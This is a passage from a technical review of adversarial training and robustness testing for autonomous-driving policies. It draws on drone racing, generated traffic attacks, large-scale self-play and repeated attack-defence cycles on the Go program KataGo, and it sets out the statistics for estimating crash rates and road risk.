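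The 64,000 simulated races used four checkpoints from each training method, so they measure those policies very precisely but can't show how much another training run would change the result.

#### Results in real flights

The league policy also flew real drones without further training. In races among two or three of these drones, every drone finished. With four, average completion was 91%. Against a five-time Swiss national champion, a single league drone completed all five races, while the champion averaged 53% completion. When three league drones raced the champion, the drones averaged 92% completion and the champion 58%.

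These flights show that the league policy works outside the simulator. Geles and colleagues report no real races for the other training methods, so the flights can't show whether training against the league worked better than training against past checkpoints alone. The samples are also small, with three races among four league drones and four races of three drones against the champion.

The main lesson for driving is that a learner's own history may lack important kinds of opponent. A team could add adversaries from other sources, such as rule-based attacks or inattentive drivers, to its pool of past versions. The racing drones competed to overtake one another, and none was rewarded for making another drone crash, so the experiment doesn't show how well a league protects against a deliberate attacker.

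### Choosing scenarios the ego can learn from

Training on a pool of scenarios raises a similar question about which ones to use most often. Mei and colleagues changed both the scenarios and the sampling rule, but the effect of each can be estimated separately from their tests. They trained on 382 recorded traffic scenes, tested on 98, and generated attacks by changing the path of one nearby car.

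The researchers counted a generated attack as solvable if, when they replayed it, a rule-based expert that knew every other car's future path could avoid a collision and complete at least 85% of the route. Training the generator to prefer solvable attacks cut the share of unsolvable ones from about 4% to 0.1%. The average minimum time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds, so the attacks remained dangerous.

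The recommended sampling rule favours scenarios that the current ego will probably fail. Simulating the whole library after every change to the ego would take too long, so a separate network predicts the ego's chance of success in each scenario. The network's inputs include the ego's actions in 149 fixed test states and the actions it would take in situations that an earlier version of the ego met in the scenario. A scenario's sampling weight is one minus the predicted chance of success.

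The table gives the crash rates and the route completion in normal traffic.

| Training scenarios | Sampling rule | Crash rate, normal traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic | Route completed, normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | Random | 18.7% | 40.3% | 73.7% |
| *CAT* attacks | Random | 16.0% | 35.8% | 75.7% |
| Solvable attacks | Random | 14.8% | 33.3% | 77.8% |
| Solvable attacks | Fixed difficulty score | 14.7% | 35.5% | 74.5% |
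| Solvable attacks | Past results | 14.9% | 35.0% | 77.1% |
| Solvable attacks | Predicted failure | 11.8% | 31.4% | 79.3% |

With random sampling, replacing *CAT* attacks with solvable ones lowered the crash rate by 1.2 percentage points in normal traffic and 2.5 points in adversarial traffic. With solvable attacks, sampling by predicted failure instead of at random lowered the crash rate by another 3.0 points in normal traffic and 1.9 points in adversarial traffic. The sampling rule therefore accounts for most of the improvement in normal traffic, and the solvable attacks for slightly more than half of it in adversarial traffic.

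These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. With solvable attacks in normal traffic, the crash rate had a spread of 2.6 points under random sampling and 1.8 under predicted failure. Removing about 4% of the attacks also had a measurable effect on training, which is surprising. One possible reason is that *CAT* selects the paths most likely to cause a collision, so unsolvable paths may have made up a larger share of the attacks that the ego faced.

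The other two priority rules were no better than random sampling at preventing crashes, and in adversarial traffic they were slightly worse. This fits the disappointing result for prioritised sampling in *CRASH*. Concentrating on difficult cases seems to help only if the estimate of difficulty is updated as the ego policy changes. Mei and colleagues argue against relying on past results for the same reason, but the differences in their data are too small to prove it.

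Sampling by predicted failure uses nearly the same weighting as prioritised fictitious self-play with an exponent of 1. That weighting can waste training on impossible cases, but here the generator had already removed nearly all of them. Nobody tested predicted failure with the original *CAT* attacks, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would work as well without this filter.

Mei and colleagues also report that their full method reached a crash rate below 16% in normal traffic with 40.6% fewer training steps than *CAT* attacks with random sampling. Solvable attacks alone reduced the steps by 27.1%. These figures exclude the work of running many saved driving policies to train the predictor. That work may be worthwhile for a library of hundreds or thousands of scenarios, but hardly for a pool of five stored adversaries.

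### Robust driving without an opponent pool

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) ran the largest self-play experiment in driving, reported in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. They trained a policy in a simulator called Gigaflow, where the current version of the policy controlled every road user, up to 150 on each map. They used no adversary and no pool of past versions. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in training, or about 9,500 years of driving, in less than ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

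The trained policy beat the best earlier systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. In 44,097 scenarios from the Waymo dataset, it had 187 collisions, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it could have avoided only five. In most of the others, the vehicles were already touching at the start or simulated traffic caused the collision by moving erratically. In Gigaflow itself, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents.

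This is the best evidence that a driving policy can become robust without a stored set of opponents. The ego still met many kinds of drivers, because each road user received its own vehicle properties and its own weights for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic rules. Some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against traffic. Drivers couldn't see each other's settings, so each had to cope with every kind.

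One network thus provided much of the variety that other methods get from a population. It may also have reduced forgetting, because the training data included both cautious and reckless drivers throughout.

Scale also reduces the need for an adversary to create rare events. Even if a dangerous encounter happens once in a million kilometres, 1.6 billion kilometres will include about 1,600 of them. The training method also discarded up to 80% of samples, those whose outcomes were close to the policy's value estimate, so unusual situations made up more of each update, much as Liu and Feng recommend.

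#### What Gigaflow leaves untested

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues didn't compare their method with one that stores past versions of the policy, so keeping a pool of them might have improved the policy further or reached the same result with less driving. The figure of 17.5 years comes from traffic in which the policy drove every vehicle. The benchmarks used other kinds of traffic, but none of it had been trained to exploit this policy. Gleave and colleagues' runner had also learned through long self-play, and a new opponent still beat it.

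Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce the approach on a smaller scale in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, with mixed results. They trained two networks on a detailed map of Tartu in Estonia, one for 630 years of driving experience and the other, a more complex Transformer, for 57. The networks scored 30 and 29 out of 100 on one benchmark in the CARLA simulator, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Both networks were also about ten times smaller than Gigaflow's and had never trained on CARLA's maps, so the difference isn't due to scale alone.

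The Transformer lost many points at traffic lights. Collisions with other vehicles weren't its main problem, and it was broadly similar to Gigaflow in this respect. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of its red-light violations and found that about 84% came from a difference between the two simulators' rules. In the other 16%, the car drove into the oncoming lane to go around the line where the training simulator checked for violations. The car also got stuck in some cases while overtaking, when it and an oncoming car both stopped and neither made way. Training against a pool of past versions wouldn't fix the red-light violations, because those versions would have trained with the same gap in the reward.

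Variety in road layouts can matter as much as variety in opponents. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tested policies trained purely by self-play in traffic that used the Intelligent Driver Model. They collided in 46.6% of tests after training on 10 maps, 10.1% after 1,000 maps and 7.6% after 50,000. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data also helped when maps were scarce, lowering the rate from 34.6% to 22.4% with 100 maps. *CRASH* used a single straight road, so its results can't show whether a better choice of opponents would still make a large difference to an ego trained on thousands of layouts.

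Self-play, which replaces scripted cars with copies of the current ego policy, doesn't always produce a more robust driver. *DriveZero* compared a policy that controlled only the ego with versions that also controlled up to ten surrounding vehicles. The self-play versions trained for 4,800 updates and the single-ego policy for 2,400, but their average scores over six driving tests were similar. Gigaflow's success may depend on its randomised driving styles and its enormous amount of practice. A team with a smaller budget can copy the driving styles more easily than the amount of practice.

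## Testing whether the hardened policy is robust

A low crash rate may mean that the ego drives well, or only that the adversaries are weak. No single test can show which is true, so a team needs several. The table lists five in the order to run them.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every ego version against every stored adversary (a cross-play table) | Forgetting, cycling and single opponents that the ego handles badly | Attacks that no stored adversary uses |
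| 2. All finished egos against the same held-out adversaries | Which training method does better on an equal test | Weaknesses specific to one ego |
| 3. Fresh adversaries trained against each finished ego | How easily a new attacker finds a weakness | Attacks that this type of adversary can't carry out |
| 4. Other kinds of attack | Overfitting to one type of adversary | Poor driving when nothing attacks |
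| 5. Ordinary traffic | Excessive caution and lost skills | Rare dangers |

### Stored and held-out adversaries

A cross-play table needs no new training if the team has kept its old egos and adversaries. Each row gives one ego's crash rates against all the adversaries, so it is easy to see if the ego does badly against just one of them. Each column gives the crash rates of successive egos against one adversary, so forgetting appears as a crash rate that falls and later rises again.

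A fair comparison of training methods should test all the egos against the same held-out adversaries, which took no part in training any of them. These adversaries can still favour one method. If a team trained them all against latest-only egos, the adversaries would specialise in the weaknesses of latest-only training. It is fairer to train extra egos with each method, then train an equal number of held-out adversaries against each group.

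Driving studies more often test policies on new traffic scenes than on new adversaries. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, trained an ego on 400 recorded scenes and tested it on 100 others. During training, an expert took over when the ego predicted danger, and the ego learned from the expert's actions. Averaged over five random seeds, the ego crashed in 9.1% of adversarial training scenes and 13.2% of adversarial test scenes. In normal traffic, it crashed in 4.8% of training scenes and 8.8% of test scenes. Testing only on the training scenes would have understated the crash rate on new scenes by about four percentage points. The attacks in both sets seem to come from the same generator, so the results don't show how the ego would handle a different kind of attack.

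### Fresh adversaries

Training a new adversary from scratch against the finished, frozen ego policy can reveal weaknesses that remain after hardening. Littman ran this kind of test with challengers, Gleave and colleagues ran it with a second blocker, and Ma and colleagues ran it in vehicle control. Kulkarni and colleagues did not run such a test.

A fair comparison requires the fresh adversaries to have the same reward, limits and number of training steps against every ego. Each ego should also face several adversaries with different random seeds, because any one of them may get stuck on a poor attack. The main result for an ego is the highest rate of avoidable crashes that any of its fresh adversaries reaches, since one successful attack is enough to show a weakness. More adversaries make a high maximum more likely, so every ego must face the same number.

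If all the fresh adversaries fail, the team still has to rule out a fault in how they were trained. It can check this by training adversaries the same way against the original, unhardened ego. If the original ego crashes in 85% of episodes and the hardened one in 15%, the training works and the hardened ego is harder to attack. If the adversaries fail against both egos, the test gives no information about robustness.

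Testing with fresh adversaries takes a lot of compute. If a team compares three sampling rules, trains five egos with each and then trains three fresh adversaries against every ego, it needs 45 adversaries. Training them takes 450 million steps in total if each trains for 10 million, as in *CRASH*.

*Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs less computation, for driving models that work from camera images. The model first drives through a recorded traffic scene while the platform stores its path. As in *CAT*, a motion predictor then proposes 32 paths for another car. The platform gives a path a higher score if it is more probable and would hit the stored path earlier, and a lower score if its motion is jerky. The model then drives the scene again while the other car follows the path with the highest score.

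Every model faces an attack based on its own driving, with the same number of candidates. The two models that Geng and colleagues tested, UniAD and VAD, completed much less of their routes under attack. But a search over 32 candidates is small, and the attacking car can't react if the model drives differently the second time.

### Nine cycles of attack and defence in Go

The clearest test of repeated attack and defence comes from the board game Go. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put KataGo through nine cycles and then attacked the final version with new adversaries. KataGo is an open-source program that plays far better than any human. It combines a neural network with a search, and the number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches.

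The experiment started with an adversary from earlier research that beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring. Amateur players can beat this adversary, and humans can easily learn to defend against the attack.

In each cycle, the defender trained against the newest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved defender. Both continued from their previous parameters. The defender played 18% of its games against the adversary and 82% against itself, to preserve its general skill. In self-play, the network learns from both sides' moves, which doubles the training data per game, so self-play supplied about 90% of the data. Tseng and colleagues chose this share after trying others. With 80% or less, the defender often became much weaker at normal Go, and with 95% or more it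 learned to resist the adversary more slowly.

At 256 visits, each new defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained with. It could usually beat all the earlier adversaries too, although its new training games used only the newest one. This was probably because its training data still included games from every previous cycle, which acted as an implicit pool of opponents. Someone looking only at a cross-play table would have concluded that the method had worked.

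New adversaries still beat the final defender. The table gives their win rates and their total training compute as a share of the defender's.

| Adversary | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-cycle adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth-cycle adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| "Atari" adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| "Atari" adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
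| "Stall" adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| "Stall" adversary | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

The ninth-cycle adversary continued from the eighth. The atari and stall adversaries never played against the intermediate defenders. The atari adversary started from an early version of the original adversary, before it had discovered the ring attack, and the stall adversary started from the final version. All three used variants of the ring attack. A person who can defend against one variant can almost certainly defend against them all, but the defender had to learn each one separately. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary from FAR.AI, the institute behind the research, also concludes that the robustness did not transfer to unseen adversaries.

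The two separately trained adversaries nearly always lost at 4,096 visits. If they had been the only opponents tested, more search would have seemed to make the defender safe, but the ninth-cycle adversary won most of its games at the same number of visits. A driving team should therefore train the last adversary for one more phase as well as training new ones.

The nine attack phases used 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used by the nine defence phases. The last attack phase alone used 1,005. The shares in the table look smaller because they count each player's whole history, and the defender's includes KataGo's original training and all the adversaries it trained against.

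A defender can look robust because the adversary testing it is weak. In cycles 5, 6 and 8, the new adversary did poorly once the defender used 16 or more visits. The ninth-cycle adversary later beat all three of those defenders, even at 4,096 visits, so a team that had stopped earlier could have wrongly concluded that few weaknesses remained. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked. Two of them had relatively short training, but the fifth-cycle adversary trained for 862 GPU-days, so a large compute budget doesn't guarantee a strong adversary.

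In later work on language models, *GPT-Red* (2026) and *CHASE* (2026) report that repeated attack and defence improved robustness on held-out tests. *CHASE* also reports diminishing returns.

### What carries over to driving

Beating every stored adversary is weak evidence that a driving policy is robust against a new one. Tseng and colleagues also suggest measuring the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. A driving team could record how many training steps a fresh adversary needs before it causes avoidable crashes in half of its episodes. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so this number is only an upper bound on the training a successful attack needs.

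Another of their standards is that a system should not fail where a person of ordinary skill, taking over at the right moment, would consistently do better. This is close to the test that uses a model driver to judge whether a crash was avoidable.

The Go win rates themselves don't carry over to driving. The adversaries trained by Tseng and colleagues won by provoking mistakes that an amateur could have avoided, whereas a driving adversary can cause a crash that no driver could prevent. The Go adversaries could also query the defender's network while choosing their moves, which gave them more information than another car would have.

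It isn't clear whether robustness is easier to achieve in driving than in Go. Requiring traffic to be plausible rules out many strange attacks, while a Go adversary may play any legal move. But speeds, gaps and road layouts vary continuously. Tseng and colleagues consider Go a favourable case because the attacker has few options and the defender is already far better than any human.

### Other kinds of attack

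An ego can resist every adversary of one type and still fail against another type. KataGo's developer had spent a year adding positions from the ring attack to its training when Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that used a different attack. The adversary induced KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then prevented KataGo from recapturing, and it won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits.

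The fix for each attack on KataGo worked, but did not protect it against the next one. After the developer added positions from the new attack to the training data too, the adversary won none of 200 games. But another adversary, after 293 more GPU-days of training, beat the updated program in 75% of games at 4,096 visits with a larger ring.

The ego should face attacks generated by different methods, such as a learned adversary and a search, and with different seeds. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes another option, MADRID, which searches for a diverse set of failures without training an adversary. A team can also attack the ego's observations, as Fan and colleagues do.

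The strength of an attack also matters. Nie and colleagues blend the parameters of a realistic traffic generator and an aggressive one, so they can change the level of aggression without retraining. A team could use this to plot the crash rate against aggression and find the level at which the ego begins to fail, which testing at a single level can't show.

Attacks based on real crashes help check whether the improvement extends beyond artificial adversaries. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) selects attacking paths with a model trained on crash videos. Ego policies trained on these attacks had success rates 9.2% higher on average across seven test settings.

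### Ordinary traffic

The last test uses ordinary scenes that were not part of training, and measures speed, route completion and unfinished episodes as well as crashes. It is necessary because hardening a policy against attacks can make it worse at ordinary tasks. After nine cycles, the final Go defender was more resistant to known attacks but weaker at normal play. It lost 66% of its games against the original KataGo network when both used 4,096 visits, even though 82% of its training games were self-play.

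Hu and colleagues' results are more encouraging. In normal test scenes, their ego crashed in 8.8% of episodes, compared with 21.2% for one trained with a standard algorithm. It drove only about 5% slower and completed more episodes successfully, so it did not avoid crashes simply by driving cautiously.

### Mean, worst case and choice of checkpoint

Suppose an ego vehicle crashes in 2% of episodes against each of nine adversaries and in 90% against a tenth. Its mean crash rate is only 10.8%, even though one attack nearly always works. Adding ten more easy adversaries at 2% would lower the mean to 6.4% without any change in the ego vehicle.

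The mean result is informative when the tests are a representative sample, for example of ordinary traffic scenes in their real proportions. The worst case matters more when the purpose is to find weaknesses, but a team testing against a pool of adversaries should report the mean as well, because it is less noisy and shows whether the ego has improved generally. The worst case can only get worse or stay the same as the pool grows, so it is comparable only between egos that faced the same adversaries or the same number of new ones.

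The measured worst-case crash rate also tends to be too high. If the true crash rate is 30% against each of ten adversaries, and each is tested for 100 episodes, the highest of the ten results will average about 37%. Repeating the worst pairing with new episodes corrects this.

The same effect makes a selected checkpoint, or saved version of the ego, look safer than it is. If ten checkpoints all have a true crash rate of 30%, the lowest of their measured rates will average about 23%. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new episodes would correct this chance error, but it may also perform unusually well against the opponents used to choose it. A team therefore needs separate groups of adversaries for choosing the checkpoint and for the final report.

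Tseng and colleagues chose each defender mainly by its win rate against the current adversary. They preferred a checkpoint from a stable stretch of training to one with an isolated good result. They then tested the final defender against adversaries they had not used for selection. If a team changes the defender after seeing such results, it needs new adversaries for the next report.

### Episodes and training runs

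An ego that never crashes in a test may still have a substantial crash rate. If it crashes with probability *p*, the chance of *n* independent episodes without a crash is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 episodes without a crash, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate is about 3%, and after 1,000 it is 0.3%. Tseng and colleagues use two-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals, which give a slightly higher limit of 3.6% for 100 episodes. By the same arithmetic, a fleet would have to drive about 272 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the US average.

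More episodes give a more precise crash rate for one trained policy, but judging the training method takes several runs. If the true crash rate varies between runs with standard deviation *s*, and a team tests *R* runs for *n* episodes each, the standard error of the method's average crash rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{R}+\frac{p(1-p)}{Rn}}$$

Suppose the average crash rate is 30% and *s* is 8 percentage points, roughly the spread in the first cycle of *CRASH*. Testing one run for 10,000 episodes gives a standard error of 8.0 points. Testing five runs for 100 episodes each lowers it to 4.1 points, using a twentieth as many episodes. The 95% interval still extends about 11 points either way, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The team should therefore publish the result of every run.

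Repeated scenes cause a similar problem. Hu and colleagues' 13.2% crash rate comes from testing policies from five training seeds on the same 100 scenes. Treating these as 500 independent episodes gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points. If the five policies tend to fail in the same scenes, the margin is closer to 7 points. Both margins are much smaller than the gap to the standard algorithm, which crashed in 43.8% of the adversarial test scenes.

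### From simulated crashes to road risk

A crash rate against adversaries is not a crash rate on the road, because the adversaries decide how often dangerous situations occur. The expected number of road crashes per kilometre is

$$\sum_k f_k\,q_k$$

where f_k is how often encounters of type *k* occur per kilometre and q_k is the probability that the ego crashes in one. Adversarial tests can help estimate q_k for the attacks they include, but they give no information about f_k.

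An ego that crashes more often under attack may be safer on the road. Suppose ego A crashes in 10% of aggressive cut-ins and ego B in 40%, but in ordinary merges A crashes once in 100,000 and B once in a million. If 10 million kilometres of driving include one aggressive cut-in and 200,000 ordinary merges, A will average about 2.1 crashes over that distance and B about 0.6.

Importance sampling can connect the two kinds of traffic if the probability of each episode is known in both:

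$$P_{\text{road}}(\text{crash})=\mathbb{E}_{\text{adv}}\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{crash}}\;\frac{p_{\text{road}}(\text{episode})}{p_{\text{adv}}(\text{episode})}\right]$$

The fraction reduces the weight of events that the adversary makes too common. Suppose the adversary cuts in during half of its episodes, ordinary drivers cut in during one in 10,000, and 40% of cut-ins lead to a crash. Cut-in crashes then occur in 20% of adversarial episodes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0002, so the estimated rate of cut-in crashes in ordinary traffic is 0.004% of episodes.

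This works only if the adversary sometimes produces every kind of crash that ordinary traffic can cause. The *CRASH* adversary doesn't explore in its final tests, so it never tries most sequences, and weighting can't correct for the missing ones. Geng and colleagues include the probability of a path in their score, but they always select the highest-scoring path, so the other paths also go untested.

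Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, come closer to providing the necessary information. They steer a model of ordinary traffic towards collisions and penalise the amount of steering, which equals the KL divergence between the steered and ordinary traffic. But the divergence is an average over all the attacks, and importance sampling needs a weight for each one. Their method also moves the generated paths towards a planned interaction at one step, which the formula doesn't account for.

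Even exact weights would give only the crash rate in simulated ordinary traffic. To estimate road risk, a team would also need to know how often each starting situation occurs per kilometre, how real drivers respond to the ego, and how closely the simulator reproduces the vehicle's sensors and braking. It could check part of this by comparing simulated and recorded rates of hard braking and near misses, which are common enough to measure on the road.
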